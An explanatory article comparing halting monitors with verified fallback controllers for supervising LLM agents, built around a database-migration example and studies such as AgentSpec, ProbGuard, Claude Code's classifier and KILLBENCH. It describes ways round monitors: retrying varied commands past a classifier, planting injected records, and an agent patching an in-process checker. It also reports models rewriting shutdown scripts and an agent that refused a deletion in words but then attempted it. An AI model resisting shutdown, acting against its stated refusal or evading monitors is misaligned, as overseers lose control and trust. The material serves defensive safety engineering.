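# Stopping unsafe AI agents at runtime: halting monitors compared with verified fallback controllers

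## Why an agent needs a safeguard outside itself, and two ways to build one

A runtime safeguard supervises an AI agent while it acts and intervenes before the agent does serious harm. Engineers need one when nobody can establish beforehand that the agent will behave safely, as is usually the case with agents built on large language models. Two older fields each offer a design. Computer security has monitors that stop a program when it is about to break a rule. Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and factory controllers, has trusted backup controllers that take over when a less trusted one puts the system at risk.

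### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

An agent uses a large language model, which on its own produces text, to take actions. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, counts a system as an agent if it can plan, use tools and complete a task. The model reads its task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, query a service or change data. Ordinary software outside the model executes the request and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it.

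An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action. A person can read a conventional program's policy in its code, but a language-model agent's policy emerges from billions of trained numbers and the text the model is given. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) therefore describes the planner at the centre of such agents as probabilistic and non-verifiable. An agent's *environment*, which control engineers call the plant, is everything its actions change, such as files and databases or a robot arm and the room around it.

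One common precaution is a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to confine the effects of an agent's actions. Yu and colleagues gave their test agents three tools (read a file, write a file, run Python code), kept them offline and blocked imports of dangerous Python modules. Sandboxing is less consistent, or at least less well documented, among deployed agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty of them, found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine. A sandbox also cannot protect what is inside it, which has to include anything the agent needs to work on.

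Take a company that has an agent move 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent does this in five steps:

1. lock writing, so that no record changes during the move;
2. copy the records;
3. check the copy against the original;
4. redirect the company's service to the new database;
5. unlock writing and delete the old copy.

Each step takes one or more tool calls. Customers cannot place an order or change an address while the lock holds, so the company requires that writes never be blocked for more than ten minutes. The environment here consists of both databases, the lock, the service and its customers. A sandbox can keep the agent away from the payroll system, but it cannot withhold the power to lock and delete, because the job requires both. This migration is the example used throughout.

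### Why testing the agent does not settle the matter

Testing is the obvious way to establish trust in an agent, and it finds real problems, some of them odd. Yu and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four tasks with at most ten turns each. When the task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", one agent refused in writing, calling the deletion unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. On a harmless task, computing an average profit from a file, an agent found the right answer early but kept recomputing it until it ran out of turns.

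The experiment used only four tasks, and those models are well behind current ones, so it gives little idea of how often today's agents fail in these ways. It does show that a model can refuse an action in text and then make the tool call anyway. This is evidence against any safeguard that consists only of instructions to the model or of the model's own statements.

Even if an agent passes every test, the results only put an upper bound on its likely failure rate. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the usual 95% confidence bound is about 3/*n*, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05. A thousand flawless migrations are thus compatible with a failure rate of about one in 330. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites commercial aviation's threshold for calling a failure "extremely improbable" as one in a billion flight hours.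 Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, at the same confidence level, would take some three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

The arithmetic is also optimistic because it assumes that test runs resemble runs in real use, which may not be true for agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent deployment, bases its argument on the claim that possible failures are open-ended and no designer can list them in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic, which says that the volume and complexity of potential behaviours "far exceeds what researchers can manually test". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some faults, such as reliance on outdated information,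 may appear only in real use, and systematic evaluations of agent reliability are scarce and unstandardised. The press release for that report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, so a clean test record may not show how they behave in use.

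An alternative is to prove the agent itself safe through *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. This works well for small programs, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that applying it directly to a large neural network runs into severe problems of scale and specification. The specification problem arises because a language model turns text into more text, while the company's requirement concerns a lock and a clock. Nobody knows how to restate that requirement as a property of the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues add that even a proven property of a model gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction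 Runtime Enforcement in AI* that an agent that keeps learning has no fixed behaviour to verify in advance, even if it happens to be safe.

A company that buys an agent is in a weaker position than the agent's developer because it often cannot see the tests. Of the thirty agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, twenty-five had no published internal safety results and twenty-three had no information on third-party testing.

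### The safeguard in the loop

In both designs, a safeguard sits between the agent and the environment, and engineers verify this smaller component instead of the agent. Hobbs and colleagues describe the arrangement for physical systems, and it applies to digital ones with little change. At each step, the environment is in a state *x*, and the agent proposes an action, the desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>. The safeguard takes the state and the proposal and issues *u*<sub>act</sub>, the action that reaches the environment. The environment then moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. The safeguard's first priority is to keep the system within its safety limits. Its second is to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as those limits allow, so that the agent can do its work.

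This scheme does not depend on how the agent arrived at its proposal, so Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification gets no harder as the agent grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the agent changes. This is a large part of the appeal for language models, which developers replace every few months. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) contends that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which a safety argument for the safeguard survives a change of agent, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against treating the safeguard as a substitute for having some confidence in the agent.

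The unverified decision-maker can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which had not intervened until then, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

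The ground-collision system enforces a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definition, treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of executions it permits. A property is a safety property if every execution it forbids has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into a permitted one. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. A *liveness property* instead requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite stretch can be continued into an execution that satisfies it.

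The company's rule about the lock is a safety property, even though it demands that customers get their access back, because it sets a deadline. "Writing is never blocked for more than ten minutes" is violated for good the instant the lock has held for longer than ten minutes. "Writing is eventually possible again" is a liveness property, because however long the lock has held, it might still open later. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* draws the same distinction for computer services in general, where a maximum waiting time is a safety property but a ban on denying someone access forever is not.

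A system can satisfy a safety property now and already be certain to violate it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. A safeguard that checks only whether the limit has been crossed will therefore sometimes act too late, and much of the theory of safeguards is about working out how early they have to act.

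Any guarantee about the loop depends on certain parts working correctly. Security engineers call these parts the *trusted computing base*. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. In the migration, it would include the software that the agent's tool calls pass through, the clock that times the lock, and the access controls that keep the agent from altering either, but not the agent itself. A small trusted base is easier to check, and the two designs begin to differ on this point.

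### Stop the agent, or hand over control

A *halting monitor* observes an agent and can only let it continue, block an action, or stop it. In the terms of the loop, *u*<sub>act</sub> is either *u*<sub>des</sub> or nothing. Computer security has used this design for decades. *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, describes such monitors as mechanisms that follow the steps of a program and terminate it if it is about to violate a policy. They include firewalls and most of the protections inside operating systems. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file, written as a security automaton, a small state machine that rejects the forbidden step. Sandboxing comes from the same field. In the 1990s the word could refer to editing a program before it ran, adding instructions that kept it from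 attempting an illegal memory reference. The great advantage of the halting design is that it needs only a written rule and a monitor the agent cannot get around, with no second decision-maker to build or trust.

The other design transfers control from the agent to a trusted *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that acts when the safeguard overrides the agent. The fallback is verified if someone has proved that it keeps the system safe when started from any of a stated set of states. Here *u*<sub>act</sub> is either the agent's proposal or the fallback's action. In the classic form, the Simplex architecture, a trusted *decision module* chooses between the two. A related device, the shield, allows only actions after which the system can still be kept safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University because factories were refusing improvements to their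 control software, fearing that a faulty update could stop production. Their 1995 paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, gives the anecdote of a plant that never adopted a better process, proven on a pilot line, because the last change to the control code had brought everything down and cost thousands of dollars.

The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take the majority's output, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the new version had no effect, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in it brought down the system. Sha and colleagues wanted a way to run new software in live operation with an older, simpler system ready to catch its mistakes. The pattern later spread to flight control and spacecraft. *GURU* (2026) traces this history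 and then applies the pattern to teams of learned agents.

Control engineers had good reason to want more than a stop button, because their environments keep changing after a controller stops. An aircraft whose flight computer has shut down is still in the air. A safeguard, as Könighofer and colleagues put it, "cannot halt the environment" while it checks whether an action is safe, so it has to supply a safe action at once.

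The Simplex architecture enlarges the trusted base, because the fallback and the logic for switching to it must also be correct. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep-learning systems, notes that engineers must work out the switching rule anew for each system. According to Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a doctoral thesis written under Sha, the architecture is useless unless engineers can separate the minimal set of functions that keeps the system safe from those that are merely desirable. For a car, it is easy to separate staying off the wall from driving well. The minimal functions of a language-model agent are much less clear. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer at the bottom of their scheme for vehicles and drones that use language models, but these machines have a physical state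 for a safe controller to act on. Yu and colleagues regard adapting the architecture to agents that work through tool calls as an open question.

The choice between the designs, or of where to use each, depends on three questions. The first is what each design guarantees, and on what assumptions. The second is what happens after an intervention, when the agent has stopped or lost control partway through a task and the environment is as its last action left it. The third is what changes if the agent is capable and works against the safeguard, looking for actions that the designers did not foresee.

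## How a monitor halts a language-model agent

Suppose the migration agent has copied the records and, without checking the copy, proposes a call to delete the old database. The call has no effect until the software around the model executes it, so a halting monitor can intercept it first. The monitor checks the call against the evidence it has, then allows it, blocks it, asks a person or ends the run.

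### What the monitor intercepts and what it sees

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds a monitor to LangChain, a widely used framework for running language-model agents. The monitor hooks into the function that runs each turn of the agent's loop and checks its rules before an action runs, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. Only the check before an action can prevent that action.

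Checking every call closely would be slow, so some monitors sort the calls first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, used in the company's coding agent. It immediately allows calls that only read or search, as well as edits inside the user's project, which version control can reverse. It sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project to a second language model, which decides whether to allow them.

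Designers also have to decide what evidence the monitor gets, and extra evidence can make it less effective. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its designers remove the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They also remove the results of tool calls, because attackers can plant instructions there. When they included both, the classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped their task. When it received only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked what the user had clearly requested.

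In the migration, such a classifier would receive the request to move the records and the call to delete the old database, but not the result of comparing the two copies, so it could not tell whether the deletion was safe. An AgentSpec rule can use the whole history of the run, but somebody has to write the rule.

### Hand-written rules

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. When the trigger occurs and every condition is true, the monitor carries out the response. In one example, for an agent with access to a bank account, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The company could write a similar rule for its migration that halts the agent when it is about to delete a database and no comparison of the copies has succeeded.

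Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe code executions. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, and in 422 cases the agent proposed code to run. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two of the benchmark's 25 categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instructions called for. Without those categories the share is 91%, which is presumably the source of the reported figure. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 of them through as harmless.

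The rules were based on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the result is good evidence that people can express such rules in AgentSpec, but weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described. The same caution applies to the simulated household robot, which completed none of its hazardous tasks once the rules were in place, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Speed is not a problem, since evaluating the conditions took under three milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the coding agent.

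Writing rules takes work, so the researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs that it had not been shown. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. One meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

### Rules about the history of a run

Many harmful sequences consist of calls that look ordinary one at a time. A payment may be dangerous because of where the agent found the account number, and a deletion because nobody approved it. Engineers can program such checks separately for each application, or they can state them in *temporal logic*, a notation for the order and timing of events, and leave the bookkeeping to a general-purpose monitor. A rule that destructive actions need prior approval looks like this:

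□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

A rule can require that at every moment (□), for every action *a* (∀*a*), if *a* is destructive, then someone has approved *a* at that moment or earlier (◆). A *metric* temporal logic adds time limits, so a rule can also require that the approval is less than 24 hours old, or that a lock has been held for no more than ten minutes.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on recorded runs from two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which individually harmless calls lead to a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending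 information out. They then ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, on the recordings, without running any agent.

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123), which is too many for a monitor that blocks whatever it flags. This happened mainly because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and has no later turn to approve anything. The rules therefore flagged nearly every risky type of action, as a keyword list would have. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which involve paying people, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks and flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

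A rule that flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data did better than one that flagged every unapproved payment. It cut false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. But an attacker can write to that data. When the researchers planted one line, formatted as an account record, that named the attacker as a known recipient, the rule missed 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. This defeated every version of the planted line without reducing detection, though an attacker who controlled the system being queried could still evade the rule.

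The study replayed recordings, which can show whether a warning would have come in time but not how an agent would react to a block. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, which is still early enough if the monitor checks calls before they run.

### Predicting a violation

Some violations build up over time, and if a monitor waits for the forbidden step, there may no longer be a good way to avoid it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The company's rule about the lock is similar. The paper's monitor estimates how likely the agent is to break the rule later and intervenes when the risk gets too high.

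Designers first build the monitor's model from recordings of the agent at work. They reduce each moment to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions (is the stove on, is the robot in the kitchen, has the time run out), and each combination of answers is a state. Counting how often the agent moves from one state to another gives a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. Some possible transitions are rare or missing in the recordings, so the program adds one to each count to prevent probabilities of zero. It then uses the chain to compute the probability that a run in the present state will never reach a forbidden one. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

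ProbGuard tested two interventions on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini as it did household tasks. One stopped the agent, and the other added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
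| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all violations, largely because it kept the agent from finishing any task. Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but they work only if the agent acts on them.

In seven driving-simulator scenarios, the monitor warned before every violation. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

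The method can carry a statistical guarantee on its estimates. The experiments used 30 recordings per task, too few for this guarantee, which would have needed at least 185 for driving and 530 for the household tasks. Even with enough recordings, the guarantee would not cover a poor choice of yes-or-no questions. The probabilities also describe the agent that produced the recordings, which is a particular drawback for language models because a company that switches to a new model should collect new recordings. The method therefore loses part of the advantage of an external safeguard, which is that it need not change when the agent does.

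### Classifiers and judging models

A classifier can apply rules that are hard to write as code. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. Keyword matching can't determine whether the user meant that. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so the classifier should block the deletion.

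The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons through whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17% on a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

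Later figures are better, though they come from different tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic examples built to find its weaknesses, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic sells the product and published all of these numbers, but they are the most detailed figures here on a monitor in everyday use. Its miss rate falls between one in twenty and one in five, depending on the test.

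### Blocking an action and ending the run

When a call fails the check, the monitor can refuse that one call or end the whole run. AgentSpec has four responses: end the run, ask the user, perform an action the rule specifies, or have the model reconsider. Performing a specified action is a simple form of fallback rather than a halt.

Ending the run at every alarm is rarely practical. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a task of 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Claude Code therefore refuses the flagged call, tells the agent why, and instructs it to look for a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once.

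When a monitor refuses a single call, the agent can try again. At a miss rate of 17%, an agent would get a dangerous action past the classifier within three tries 43% of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that has blocked a command will probably block a near copy of it, but an agent looking for a way around the block would vary its attempts. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code stop the model and refer the decision to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, Claude Code terminates the process.

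A monitor can ask a person to approve or block an action, but people approve almost everything. Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission requests. In one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. The true figure may be higher, because the testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Approval rates probably also depend on how often the software asks and what it asks about. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

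A complete stop also has to terminate the processes that the agent started and revoke its credentials. AgentSpec's stop response replaces the pending action with the one that finishes the task, after which the agent proposes no more actions. But if the migration agent had already started a copying job on the database server, that job would continue, and the agent's password would still open the database.

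Revocation is easier if permissions lapse by themselves. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for an approved action. The token expires after a set time and contains a number that is valid only once, so nobody can store up approvals and use them after a halt. Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, and the paper is about the company's own product.

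### Where the switch has to sit

An agent that can reach its monitor may be able to disable it. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that this is true of any control that runs inside the agent's process, because a Python program can replace functions in its own memory, including the one that does the checking. AgentSpec's hooks in the LangChain loop would be vulnerable in this way if the agent's code runs in the same process. Dobrin and Chmiel also cite tests by Palisade Research in which reasoning models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

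From this they derive four requirements for the placement of a control:

1. It runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
2. It sits on the only path to action. Every consequential action passes through it before taking effect, whether or not the agent chooses to call it. This is the *no-bypass condition*.
3. It is *fail-closed*: if the control is broken, unreachable or returns an answer that does not verify, the action does not happen.
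4. It records every approval in a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the control itself does not hold.

According to the paper, many products fail the second requirement because they rely on the agent's software to call the check. Even a correct monitor gives no protection against an agent that bypasses it. The fourth requirement lets outsiders discover that a compromised control has been approving actions against its own policy, but it does not prevent those actions.

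Fail-closed design applies to the whole system as well as to single requests. In ARYA's design, the agent will not start unless it can reach the kernel, the company's name for its control, and it stops taking consequential actions if the kernel goes too long without responding. Disabling the kernel therefore disables the agent, but this also means that anyone who can overload the kernel can stop all work. In the migration, if the kernel crashed while the lock was on, the call that releases the lock would also fail.

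The company tested the kernel on another of its products, a self-improving "world model" that modifies its own components and is not a language-model agent. In a copy of the production system, a purpose-built adversary used this program to attempt 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core, which includes the policy and the kernel itself, and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 further modifications, 91 of them harmless. In a separate series of 6,240 requests, many with forged or reused credentials, none bypassed the kernel.

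Dobrin and Chmiel state several limits. Their tests prove nothing about types of attack they did not think of. They assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of the component that stores the policy. They did not confirm that the changes the kernel approved took lasting effect, and no outside team has attacked a live installation. The figure of 704 refusals is also less impressive than it looks, because they give the same reason for every one, that changes to the core need a signed authorisation.

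The paper also reports a computer-checked proof that the kernel's client fails closed. The proof covers only one function, which decides whether to send a request after recent failures and has twelve possible input combinations. The company has tested the code that evaluates policies and signs tokens, but has not proved it correct.

### Halting an agent that someone else runs

The agent's operator runs all these monitors. If someone else's agent is misusing a website, the site's owner has no access to the agent's loop, processes or credentials, and can change only what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can make such an agent stop.

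The benchmark has 550 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning sites for security holes. The researchers ran them with several models and four types of agent, including one instructed to ignore attempts to stop it and one built on a model stripped of its safety training. They placed one of four halting texts on the second page the agent visited. They mainly measured how often the agent halted as soon as it met the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused the task.

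The best text, produced by an automated search, halted 47% of these runs on average. The rate reached 98% for an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could view images. Averaged over all four texts, it was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4. Instructions to ignore such texts cut the best one's success rate with Grok-4.3 from 71% to 31% of all runs. These rates are upper limits because the researchers made sure that the agent received the text. Each rate comes from a single round of tests.

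The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. On 250 harmless tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded 78.7% of the time on unmodified pages and 22% of the time with the best halting text. With another text that was almost as good at stopping harmful runs, it succeeded 0.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that site owners limit this damage by placing the text only where misuse would be most serious, such as payment pages and account settings.

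## What stopping an agent can and cannot guarantee

Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that every rule a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property. This limit applies even to a monitor that sees every tool call before it runs, never misapplies its rule, and cannot be bypassed.

### Why halting enforces only safety properties

A halting monitor decides whether to stop an agent based on the steps the agent has taken so far and the one it is about to take. It has no information about what the agent will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions from this on the rules a monitor can enforce. It must be possible to judge each run without comparing it to other runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the agent does later can make up for it, because the agent might stop before doing so. Every violation must also show up after a finite number of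 steps, or the monitor could never act on it. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

A security automaton makes this concrete. Say the company wants the agent to redirect its service only after a successful comparison of the two databases, and to delete the old database only after redirecting. An automaton with three states can enforce this, starting from "unchecked":

| Current state | Comparison succeeds | Agent copies records | Agent redirects service | Agent deletes old database |
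|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | go to Checked | stay | halt | halt |
| Checked | stay | go to Unchecked | go to Redirected | halt |
| Redirected | stay | halt | stay | stay |

The current state is all the monitor remembers about the run. "Halt" marks a step for which the automaton has no next state.

A further rule that the agent must eventually release the lock would be a liveness property. The automaton can have a fourth state, "locked", but no "halt" entry in that state's row would enforce the rule, because halting the agent would only keep it from releasing the lock. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

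Rules against leaking information fail for a different reason. Whether an agent's message gives away a secret depends on what the agent would have written had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after the agent reads the secret, but this also halts harmless runs, and the strictest rule allows no runs.

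### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can end the program but can also drop an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. A monitor that can both drop and insert actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, although Schneider had thought that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one made no material difference.

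A halting monitor cannot enforce the rule that a run that sets a lock must release it before ending. A run that ends with the lock set breaks this rule, but one more action would have satisfied it, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by inserting the missing release.

An edit automaton can also hold actions back until it has seen a complete, acceptable sequence, then release them together. In a purchase, for example, the monitor can withhold the goods until the payment arrives. This works less well for language-model agents, because they usually need the result of one call to choose the next. The migration agent cannot compare the databases while the monitor is holding back the copying.

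For such agents, the ability to insert actions is more useful, but it requires a more capable monitor. To release the lock, the monitor needs access to the database and a way to determine that releasing the lock is the right repair, which already makes it a small fallback controller.

### The environment keeps going

Schneider's theorem shows that halting can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. The theory treats a halted run as finished, which is reasonable for a program that affects nothing outside itself. The company's ten-minute rule for the lock is a safety property, but halting the agent cannot enforce it because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that this is true of time limits in general, though a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable because halting the program also stops the count. The company needs a limit in minutes because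 customers are waiting to place orders.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, gives an exact condition for when a monitor can enforce a rule by halting a program. It divides events into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. The monitor must stop every run that breaks the rule and leave every compliant run alone. Halting can achieve this only if every violation can be traced to an event the monitor could have prevented. This condition is also sufficient if a run in which nothing has happened complies and a program can work out which unfinished runs can still comply.

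In the lock example, we can model time as a clock that ticks once a minute. A run consisting of the lock and ten ticks complies with the rule, so the monitor must allow it. The eleventh tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can observe that tick but not prevent it.

Halting can generally enforce a rule that forbids an action for a set time, but not one that requires an action by a deadline. Basin and colleagues give the example of banning logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing logins. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must receive a delivery within three time units. A program can check before deployment whether a rule is enforceable by halting if engineers write the rule as a finite automaton or in a suitable temporal logic, though the check can require a lot of memory.

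A monitor's powers can also vary from one action to another. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends the analysis to an ordering of levels of control. In the migration, a monitor might be able to refuse a deletion and release the lock on its own, but have no control over the clock.

The consequences of a halt depend on when it happens:

| Last completed step | What the halt leaves behind | Ten-minute rule |
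|---|---|---|
| None | Old database in use, writing open | Kept |
| 1. Lock writing | Old database in use, writing blocked | Broken |
| 2. Copy records | Unchecked copy, writing blocked | Broken |
| 3. Check the copy | Two matching databases, writing blocked | Broken |
| 4. Redirect the service | New database in use, writing blocked | Broken |
| 5. Unlock and delete | New database in use, writing open | Kept |

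Only the last of the five states that follow a step is safe to stop in. Suppose the agent sets the lock at 12:00. At 12:04 it proposes to delete the old database without having checked the copy. The monitor halts the agent, which saves the customer records. But the lock stays on, and unless someone else releases it, the company breaks its own rule at 12:10.

Step 5 has two actions, unlocking and deleting the redundant database. A halt between them leaves only the redundant database behind if the agent unlocks first, but leaves the lock on if it deletes first.

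If the rule is instead that no customer record may be lost, the agent can safely stop in every state in the table. Whether a halt is safe therefore depends on the rule as well as on when the agent stops.

### Doing nothing as a fallback

Let *N* be the set of states from which the environment will never break the safety property if the agent takes no further action. The environment includes jobs the agent has already started. Halting in a state *x* is safe exactly when *x* is in *N*. A kill switch is therefore a special case of the fallback design in which the fallback controller does nothing, and *N* is that controller's recoverable region.

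A halting monitor cannot count on an unverified agent to return to *N*, so to guarantee the property it must refuse any action that could lead out of *N*. In the migration, the first such action is setting the lock, so the monitor can guarantee the ten-minute rule only by preventing the migration. A fallback that releases the lock has a larger recoverable region, which includes every locked state with enough time left for the release. Engineers can also enlarge *N* by changing the environment. If the database releases the lock by itself after nine minutes, halting never breaks the ten-minute rule.

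The same condition applies to pauses. Könighofer and colleagues describe a safeguard that analyses the agent's possible next actions during the run, with no upper limit on how long this takes. They recommend it only where pausing the agent to wait does no harm. A monitor that asks a person for approval also pauses the agent, and in the migration the ten minutes keep running while it waits.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds this condition into a system for agents that use tool calls. The agent attaches to each call a proof that the call will respect the agreed constraints. A trusted program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. Between calls, the program runs its own control step. It waits only if waiting one more period cannot break a constraint. Otherwise, it corrects the problem or closes the contract.

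In one example, a travel agency's agent has 30 days to arrange a trip, and the system holds 300 euros as the agency's fee. If the deadline gets close, the control step refunds the money while there is still time. Ending the contract therefore takes steps of its own, which must also respect the constraints.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold whatever the agent does, assuming, among other things, that the system's models of the tools cover everything the tools can do. The system can safely refuse every call the agent makes, but only because the control step can still act. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often an agent would find its proofs in time.

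### When the monitor makes mistakes

So far the monitor has applied its rule without error, but classifiers and judging models make mistakes. If a monitor raises a false alarm on a fraction α of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it halts a harmless run of *n* actions with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

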